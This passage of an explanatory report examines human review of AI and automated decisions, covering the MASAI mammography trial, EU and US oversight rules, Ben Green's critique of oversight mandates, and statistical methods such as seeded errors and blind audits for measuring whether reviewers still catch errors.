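| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
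| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in cancers found at screening is statistically significant, but the fall in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, because its confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The result still met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading.

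With about 53,000 women in each group, these rates mean that radiologists with AI found about 74 more cancers at screening, and about 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Of the remaining 63 extra cancers, some would probably have been found later, and others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment (overdiagnosis). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's paper, takes the extra detections as a sign of real benefit because most of these cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. It also can't separate the benefit of the triage from that of showing radiologists the AI's findings.

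### What makes a reduction in review a tested one

MASAI's most useful measure for other organisations is the number of cancers found between screenings. These are found when a woman develops symptoms or sees a doctor, regardless of the radiologist's reading, so they reveal errors missed at screening. A comparison group with full review shows how many to expect. The payments company could do the same by dropping review for a random half of the 250 safest payments, keeping it for the rest, and counting the frauds that customers later report in each half.

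HMRC ran a pilot too, but then dropped the employment check from the process it had tested, so the pilot's results were little help in predicting how many families the rollout would wrongly suspend.

A person also still looked at every mammogram in MASAI, and that seems to matter. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a separate study of past screenings, found that the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to only 45 per cent of the cancers that appeared between screenings. Standard screening had missed those cancers as well, so a second reader might not have found them. But the result is a reason not to leave mammograms with lower scores unread. Auto-closing an email removes its only reader, so MASAI's results don't justify it.

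The result may not carry over to other software or other hospitals. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google tried its mammography AI at 12 sites, the images differed enough from the earlier test data that the AI's threshold needed resetting. A hospital that copied a threshold without checking it could send too many women to a single reader.

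### How the fixes after failures compare

The organisations in the earlier cases mostly chose other remedies, such as staged release, hard limits and narrower permissions. None of the experiments above tested these, so the case for them rests on how they work and on what happened in the incidents.

| Fix | Example | Evidence that bears on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sign-off | Peer review at AWS | Cymek's second inspectors searched for less time when they could see the first one's marks | The second person may rely on the first |
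| Staged release | CrowdStrike's rings of machines | The 2024 fault crashed machines at once, so a small first ring would have exposed it | Rare or slow faults can pass through |
| Hard limits | Citigroup's block on large baskets | Existing blocks cancelled $248 billion of orders after the trader had overridden the warnings | Errors below the limit get through |
| Narrower permissions | Limits on what an AI agent can delete | The role involved in the AWS interruption had broader permissions than expected | Staff may widen them again to get work done |

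Of the four remedies, extra sign-off is the one that experiments come closest to testing, and the results aren't encouraging unless the second reviewer can't see the first one's decision. It is also the only one that depends on somebody staying attentive each time. An organisation that adds it could follow the experiments by hiding the first approval, or by putting the evidence that would reveal an error on the same screen.

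Staged release suits faults that are common and appear quickly. If a fault affects one machine in 10,000, a first release to 1,000 machines has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. A false diagnosis in a medical record may cause no visible problem for months, so releasing an AI scribe to one clinic first would help only if someone there compared its notes with the recordings.

Hard limits and narrower permissions work even when nobody is paying attention, unlike warnings and training, but they also stop legitimate work. Engineers might find ways around a restriction that blocks them every day, as many Claude Code users did with approval prompts. A limit that staff rarely reach in normal work, such as Citigroup's $4 billion block, is more likely to stay in place.

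## What do laws and supervisors require of human review?

The market-access rule that Knight Capital broke requires automatic limits. Most newer rules on AI and automated decisions rely on a person instead. Some require that person to examine every case, while others require only that the person be able to do so.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
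| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk AI | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk AI | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Applies from the same dates |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that use personal data to make decisions about people | No significant decision by automation alone, with exceptions | In force since 2018 |
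| California SB 1120 | Health insurers | A clinician's decision on whether care is medically necessary | In force since January 2025 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Health insurers | A medical director's individual review before a denial | In force since July 2026 |
| US law on clinical decision support | Software makers that want to avoid regulation as a medical device | Advice whose basis a clinician can review independently | In force since 2016 |
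| US guidance on model risk | Banks, mainly large ones | Sound management of the risks from models | Replaced in April 2026, not binding |

### The AI Act's oversight duties

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system, from deployers, which use it.

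Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, a provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
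- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The article doesn't specify what share of errors these people should catch. For software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it requires at least two competent people to verify a match "separately" before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Cymek's experiments suggest that the rule's value may depend on whether the second person can see the first one's answer, which the article doesn't specify.

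*Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, requires the deployer to give the oversight role to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These duties address several of the problems in the Polish job centres, where advisers had little training and some managers forbade overrides. "Support" could reasonably include enough time per case, but the article gives no figure and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial-services law.

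Neither article would protect the payments reviewer. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts software for detecting financial fraud.

The EU has also postponed both articles, because the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could install a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and stay exempt indefinitely by leaving the design alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption favours systems that have been in use for a long time, when complacency is most likely.

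A related duty on "AI literacy" already applies, but the same regulation weakened it in July 2026 because the EU wanted to reduce the burden on smaller companies. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development. The effect on checking is hard to predict, since the Lahore trials couldn't show how much training helps.

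### Can a regulator enforce awareness?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no EU law before the Act that names a cognitive bias. They argue that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias will be hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. A provider might claim to have met the duty by adding a paragraph about the bias to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. In their view, a regulator could treat the occurrence of automation bias as evidence that the provider failed to meet the duty.

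The regulator would then have to prove that automation bias occurred. When the payments reviewer wrongly holds a payment to a familiar supplier, she may have deferred to the software or been suspicious of the payment herself, and we can't tell which from one decision. An experiment might show this, but recreating her working conditions would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look at what the overseers had been told and check time stamps for signs of inattention.

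It may also be unclear which decisions were wrong. In one example, a provider of hiring software treats it as a sign of unfairness if the selection rate for women is below 80 per cent of the rate for men. An employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, so the ratio is 75 per cent. The employer may still judge the process fair, and interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal. If people disagree about whether the software's output was unfair, it is hard to show that a reviewer was biased in accepting it.

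The Act also gives the awareness duty to the provider, even though the deployer controls workload, training and staffing, which contribute to overconfidence. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read with Article 14, so that deployers share the duty. This reading is plausible, but no court can have applied it to a live case yet.

A provider worried about liability might design its system to encourage people to reject outputs. That would reduce errors of commission, but people would also reject good advice, which would harm the deployer and the people it makes decisions about.

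These objections are strongest when a case depends on a single decision. A regulator with records of a whole queue could more easily show that review was poor. For example, Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds per denial would be evidence of poor review whatever the doctors were thinking. The six months of logs under Article 26 could provide such evidence, but only if the system records how long each case was open.

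*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also finds that traditional compliance testing doesn't easily fit a requirement for effective oversight. It notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements. Laux and Ruschemeier want the EU's technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias. They think the best test might be an experiment on the actual oversight arrangement, but expect little willingness to pay for one. Their cheaper alternative is a checklist of the bias's known causes and remedies. An inspector could verify some items, such as workload, without knowing what any reviewer was thinking.

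### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

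A 2023 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rule by having an employee confirm each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. The court held that the agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as applying even if the loan officer has real power to decide differently.

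Suppose loan officers at one lender reject 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and never approve a loan without a good score. They may still read every file carefully. A regulator might have to show that they were over-relying on the score to apply the AI Act's awareness duty. Under the SCHUFA test, it would have to show that the score largely determined the result, which is easier to establish from the lender's records and policies. Some cases would still be unclear, because the test's word "strongly" doesn't set a percentage.

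A lender could therefore meet its duties under Articles 14 and 26 and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. But Laux and Ruschemeier warn that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove whether a person really made a decision.

The same problem arises outside lending. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool and calls this a classic case of automation bias. Frequent agreement alone doesn't establish that, but it does suggest that the tool had a large influence, which is closer to what the court considered in SCHUFA. (Separate data-protection rules cover policing.)

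### Insurers and clinical software

Arizona has one of the most direct requirements for human review. Under HB 2175, as enacted, a health insurer's medical director must "individually review" a denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". According to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary, the law also covers refusals to authorise care in advance and took effect on 1 July 2026.

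An earlier version, the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2175* (2025), barred insurers from using artificial intelligence to deny claims. The final wording is broader because "any other source" also includes a colleague's advice and fixed-rule software, which Cigna's PxDx probably was. It is also more permissive, since an insurer can use AI as long as the director doesn't rely on it alone.

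The word "individually" should rule out approving denials in batches. But the law as quoted sets no minimum time and doesn't say which records the director must open, so a director who glances at each file and agrees with the software might claim to have complied. Arizona medical directors also no longer have to sign written refusals to authorise care, though insurers must keep a record of who was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. Dropping the signature loses little because it was weak evidence of a review.

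California's SB 1120 bars insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires a licensed physician or another competent clinician to make that decision. The software must also consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and can't rely only on data about groups. This requirement addresses the main complaint about tools like nH Predict, which compares each patient with a database of others. SB 1120 took effect 18 months before the Arizona law, which the Arizona Medical Association introduced and says in *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) sets a national precedent. The association describes its law as covering commercial insurance, while the UnitedHealth lawsuit concerns Medicare Advantage, a federal programme.

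Since 2016, US law has excluded some software that advises doctors from the definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's device regulation, if it lets a clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations. The aim is that clinicians shouldn't have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so AI for mammograms and colonoscopy doesn't qualify. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026.

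This test applies to the product and doesn't require the clinician to check anything. The Lahore doctors could compare the model's advice with the full written case and still did worse when some of the advice was wrong. So a maker can give doctors everything they need for an independent review without knowing how many will do one.

### Bank models and security alerts

Bank supervisors mostly regulate how banks test their models, and less often how staff treat each output. From 2011, US supervisors told banks, in guidance known as SR 11-7, to validate and monitor their models and to have them challenged by informed people independent of the developers. A bank could follow this guidance and still give a payments reviewer 72 seconds per case.

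Three US regulators replaced SR 11-7, the earlier guidance on model risk management, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new version is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* says it applies to banks above that size, but the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says it applies to all the institutions the FDIC supervises. The regulators also withdrew separate documents on credit-scoring and anti-money-laundering models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

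The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but still covers other AI models. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the regulators as calling the excluded technologies "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank uses one model to score payments for fraud and a language model to summarise them, the guidance covers only the score. The reviewer may see both on the same screen, and the fluent summary may well be harder to check.

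Banks still have obligations for the excluded systems. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) explains that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but will if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators also plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Better rules might follow, but for now each bank has to decide how much human review these systems need.

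The UK has no separate AI rulebook for banks, and the FCA relies on its existing rules. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this as a "wait-and-see" approach. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer-protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to prevent harm. Regulators can reasonably reply that existing rules were enough to fine Citigroup and Starling for failures of automated systems. But both fines came years after the faults began, and clearer guidance might help banks find such faults earlier.

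None of the rules in the table specifically requires a person to review a security alert that software has closed. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include alert triage. Article 22 of the GDPR might apply if software then did something that seriously affected a person, such as suspending an employee, but dismissing an alert about a suspicious email wouldn't normally qualify. A contract or industry rules may still require a security team to review closed alerts.

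### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that rules like these can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 policies and reasoned as follows:

1. The policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms and correct their errors.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
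3. Requiring oversight therefore creates a false sense of security. It makes flawed algorithms easier to adopt and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.
4. Agencies should instead have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it.

The first premise fits Arizona's individual review but describes other rules less well. Article 14 also requires systems to be designed so that people can understand and stop them, and bank guidance calls for tests of the model itself.

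The evidence for the second premise is good if "can't" means "often don't under ordinary conditions". Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands. But the analysts in Microsoft's trial caught about half of the attacks the AI had wrongly cleared, and warning cues helped the Lahore doctors. These results don't show that the role is impossible, since an agency could use results like them to design better oversight.

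The third premise is harder to test because it depends on what agencies would have done without the rule. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". HMRC's claim that its Child Benefit suspensions weren't automated fits this concern. Robodebt and Michigan's fraud findings fit it less well, because both governments went ahead after reducing or removing human review. They didn't need a reviewer to make the system look acceptable.

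In 2020, an algorithm used to set exam grades in England gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS says the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. The group may have made the process look better supervised than it was, but the government still abandoned the grades within days of the protests that followed.

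Defenders of human review can reply that one of its purposes is to let people contest decisions. Someone wrongly refused a loan needs a person who will listen and has the power to change the result, even if that person is poor at spotting errors unprompted. This argument is convincing for reviews that follow a complaint, because the reviewer knows what is supposed to be wrong and may have a payslip or medical record that the software never saw. Errors are also much more common among appealed decisions. In the inspector general's review of Medicare Advantage denials, nearly all appeals had succeeded.

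The reply doesn't justify a routine sign-off that the affected person never hears about. It also helps only those who complain. Of every 10,000 denials in that review, 1,710 were overturned and 8,200 were never appealed. If the unappealed denials were wrong only a quarter as often as the appealed ones, about 1,950 wrong denials would stand, more than the 1,710 corrected on appeal. Successful challenges can also leave the cause of the errors in place, as the tribunal rulings against Robodebt did.

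An agency could be required to provide evidence in advance, as Green demands, and still offer appeals, so the reply is not an objection to his remedy. Cost is a more serious objection, because few agencies could run a trial as large as MASAI. A small agency might reasonably start with a pilot, provided it keeps the check it tested when it expands the system. HMRC removed its check when it expanded.

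## How can an organisation measure whether its reviewers still catch errors?

Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. The rates at which reviewers override or agree with the software are the easiest figures to collect, but neither measures how many errors reviewers miss.

A low override rate may mean that the software is good or that reviewers aren't checking its output. Similarly, careful and careless users of Claude Code could have the same approval rate. In the earlier notation, the override rate is *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*, and a company can't work out *e*, *d* and *f* from that rate alone.

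Recording the reasons for overrides helps a little. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, tells organisations to log each override and the reason for it. An auditor can then separate the good overrides from the bad ones and count the errors the reviewer caught. The auditor can't use the log to find the errors the reviewer missed, because the reviewer gives no reason for those approvals. A falling override rate is still a useful warning if the software and the mix of cases stay the same.

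### Agreement after seeing the AI's answer

Elastic, which sells security software, uses AI agents in its own security operations centre. Musquez (2026) reports in *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* that the agents' "verdict correctness" rose from 60 to 92 per cent after they got more background on each alert, including how analysts had closed similar cases. Elastic calculates this by comparing the AI's verdict with the analyst's reason for closing the case, but the analyst can read the AI's summary before closing it.

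The 60 per cent figure may be the more independent measurement, because analysts had stopped reading the early summaries, which they found too unreliable. After the agents improved, analysts began checking the summary and closing the case right away. Suppose analysts who didn't see the new verdicts would reach the same verdict in 84 per cent of cases, and those who did see them would accept half of the verdicts they would otherwise have disagreed with. Measured agreement would then be 92 per cent. The agents probably did improve, since they had much more relevant information, but we can't tell by how much.

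Accepted errors can also spread. Under one agent's instructions, the analyst's closing reason "should be seen as the truth", so an accepted wrong verdict becomes evidence for the same verdict next time. Elastic has since added a "Close Case: AI Correct" button that fills in the closing notes and closes the case in one click. Elastic could get a better figure by hiding the AI's summary on a small random share of cases until the analyst has decided.

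### Stellar Cyber's 99.7 per cent

High agreement is also easy to reach when attacks are rare. If 3 in 1,000 alerts are real attacks, a system that labels every alert harmless is right 99.7 per cent of the time but misses every attack.

Stellar Cyber, another security vendor, published an agreement rate of 99.7 per cent in August 2026. The match with the example is a coincidence. Its software escalated 1,875 alerts as real threats during customer trials, so it clearly didn't call everything harmless. But the agreement rate doesn't reveal how many attacks it missed, and two press accounts differ on how many alerts it closed:

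| | Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* (2026), a reprint of the company's release | Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts evaluated | 138,475 | 138,475 |
| Closed as false positives | 64% of alerts (about 88,600) | 8,047, or 64% of verdicts |
| Escalated as real | 15% of alerts (about 20,800) | 1,875 |

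If 8,047 is 64 per cent of the verdicts, there were about 12,570 verdicts, and 1,875 is 15 per cent of that number. The percentages therefore probably refer to verdicts, and the other 126,000 or so alerts may not have received a verdict. According to Stellar Cyber's product manual, *Alert Auto Triage*, the software by default automatically analyses only cases with a severity score of 75 or higher, which may be why.

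If the 99.7 per cent also refers to verdicts, analysts and the AI disagreed on about 38 alerts. If all 38 were attacks that the AI had closed, and all 1,875 escalated alerts were real, the AI would have missed about 2 per cent of the attacks. If all 38 were false alarms, the disagreements would reveal no missed attacks. In either case, if the AI had closed another 40 attacks and analysts had also called them harmless, those 40 would count as agreement.

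It is also unclear how independently the analysts judged the alerts. In normal use, the software gives its verdict before the analyst reviews the alert, although the trials may have worked differently. Stellar Cyber says its software closes false positives "before a human ever opens them", which leaves open whose verdict those closures agreed with.

To measure the miss rate, analysts would have to investigate a random sample of the alerts that were closed or logged as informational, without seeing the AI's verdicts. They would also need to confirm how many of the escalated alerts were real. The company's release refers readers to a full account of the methodology, where a buyer could look for those results.

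CrowdStrike reports that its triage AI agreed with the company's experts more than 98 per cent of the time, a figure with the same weakness. *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, also from CrowdStrike, is more useful because it reports precision, the share of verdicts of one kind that are correct. On a separate test set, 98 per cent of the system's high-confidence "false positive" verdicts were right. If a live queue had the same mix of cases, about 200 of every 10,000 detections closed on this basis would not be false positives.

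Measures of speed don't show whether reviewers still catch errors. Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber 7.0 adds measurable workflows for AI-powered SOCs* (2026) describes new metrics such as the time from opening a case to resolving it. That time would also fall if analysts stopped investigating.

### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that an organisation places in the work queue to see whether reviewers catch it. The payments company could take 12 past frauds, attach a wrong "release" recommendation to each, and mix them into the reviewer's 400 payments. They would look like any other payments on her screen, and the company would block the transfer if she approved one. If she stopped nine of the 12, her estimated detection rate would be 75 per cent.

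One shift gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors a reviewer catches. If she catches nine of 12, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 43 to 95 per cent. With 75 of 100, it narrows to about 65 to 83 per cent.

Airports have long used this method. Their x-ray systems add pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives to the pictures of some passengers' bags, usually 1 to 4 per cent. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat and immediately learns whether it was a test. If it was, she must inspect the bag again without the false image, since the bag might also contain a real weapon.

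In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images weren't too easy, meaning 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. The rest was chance, such as who got the harder images.

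They consider 0.7 enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a low score has consequences for the individual. The formula they use to predict how reliability rises with more tests is:

*r*₂ = *kr*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁)

Here *r*₁ is the original reliability and *r*₂ is the reliability with *k* times as many tests. Starting from 0.7 with 100 tests, a screener would need about 170 tests to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. If the payments company's reviewers differ from each other as much as the screeners did, 12 seeded errors a shift would give it a first indication after nine shifts, but it would need about 33 shifts before it could fairly discipline anyone.

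The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners' scores on the false images predicted their results in these covert tests, which is good evidence that the scores measure something relevant. But someone who catches 85 per cent of the images won't necessarily catch 85 per cent of real weapons. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a modest correlation between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another.

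### When reviewers can spot the test

Screeners report that they sometimes notice a false image because it looks artificial, for example when a projected bomb lies at an odd angle to the other items in the bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners inspect 600 such images, with and without the threats. Poor alignment made threats easier to find, but a bomb that seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, made no clear difference.

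About one image in six had an alignment problem. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without these problems, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8 per cent of the false threats instead of 11.7 per cent. The distortion is small, but this is a mature system whose operators regularly replace images. A payments company's first seeded errors might be much easier to recognise as tests. If a reviewer recognised one in six as a test and caught 60 per cent of the others, her measured detection rate would be 67 per cent.

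Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, even when reviewers don't realise they were planted. In Microsoft's phishing trial, for example, the AI had originally identified all the attacks correctly. An organisation could instead plant mistakes its software actually made, but it only knows about the ones somebody has found, so the test would leave out any error that every reviewer missed.

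Seeding may also raise the reviewer's detection rate, because people find frequent targets more easily. She normally faces eight errors a shift, so 12 more would make errors two and a half times as common. Airports want the higher detection rate, but the result would then apply only while the seeding continued.

A screener who flagged every bag would catch every fake threat, so the payments company would also need to count how often its reviewers stop legitimate payments.

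### Blind audits of closed cases

Some alerts are closed without any reviewer seeing them, so seeded errors can't test reviewers on those alerts. A security centre can instead give analysts a random sample of these closed cases as ordinary work, hiding the AI's verdict so that it doesn't influence their judgement.

Suppose the sample contains no missed attacks. If a share *p* of all closed cases were real attacks, the chance of finding none in *n* cases would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 closed cases are attacks, the centre therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a miss. A centre that closes 10,000 alerts a month would get these limits:

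| Audited cases, none of them attacks | Upper limit on the share that are attacks | Attacks that could still be missed each month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Even ten missed attacks may be a large share of the total. If the centre faces 30 real attacks a month, a clean audit of 3,000 cases can't rule out that the centre missed ten of those attacks, and a clean audit of 900 can't rule out that it missed all 30.

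These limits assume that the auditors recognise every attack. If they miss one in five, the limit after 3,000 clean cases rises from 1 to 1.25 in 1,000, or 12 to 13 attacks a month. If they recognise every attack but find one that the reviewers missed among the 3,000 cases, the limit rises to about 1.6 in 1,000.

At the 75 minutes per investigation reported in the Prophet Security survey, auditing 3,000 cases would take 3,750 hours, or about a month's work for 23 analysts. The centre could instead audit 250 cases a month for a year, which would occupy about two analysts, but the software might change several times before the audit was complete. Small audits are also likely to miss a particular attacker. If five of the 10,000 alerts closed in a month were malicious, an audit of 250 would have only about a 12 per cent chance of including any of them.

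A centre can improve those odds by choosing riskier cases, such as those where the AI was less confident. It should keep these cases separate from any random sample, because the 3/*n* rule applies only to random samples.

### Working without the AI

Having reviewers periodically work without the software's recommendations can show whether they have kept their skills. Suppose the payments reviewer catches 40 per cent of seeded frauds when the software marks them "release". If she catches 80 per cent when the recommendations are hidden, she can still recognise fraud, and the problem is how she responds to the software. If she catches 40 per cent both times, she probably lacks the skill, the information or the time.

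Comparing a reviewer's results with her own from before the software arrived would give better evidence of deskilling, provided the cases were equally difficult. Even then, she might score lower because she was making less effort, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy study.

The company could hide the recommendations for half a shift each month. At the same seeding rate, each reviewer would see six seeded frauds a month and need about 17 months to reach 100. A team of ten would reach 100 in two months, which is enough to track the team's skill but not to judge individuals.

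### Who uses these measures

Airport security has the best-established programme. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores on false threat images fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their results. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the use of these images in UK cabin baggage screening is regulated, and the company has supported it for more than 20 years.

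Elsewhere, planted errors appear mainly in research. Evans and colleagues inserted mammograms into a hospital's queue, and Anthropic showed paid testers dangerous commands it had planted. The ICO lists "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information, only as an option to consider. It more firmly expects organisations to document the sampling method, sample size and acceptable error rate for testing their AI systems.

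Public examples of routine blind audits are harder to find. The quarter of SANS respondents who said they tracked recall may run something similar, but the survey figure doesn't show how. According to a summary in *Articles by Maggie Musquez*, Elastic has let AI close 12 per cent of its cases without an analyst and has published the AI's accuracy at each confidence level. If Elastic measured that accuracy against the judgements of analysts who had already seen the AI's verdict, the figures could make auto-closing look safer than it is.
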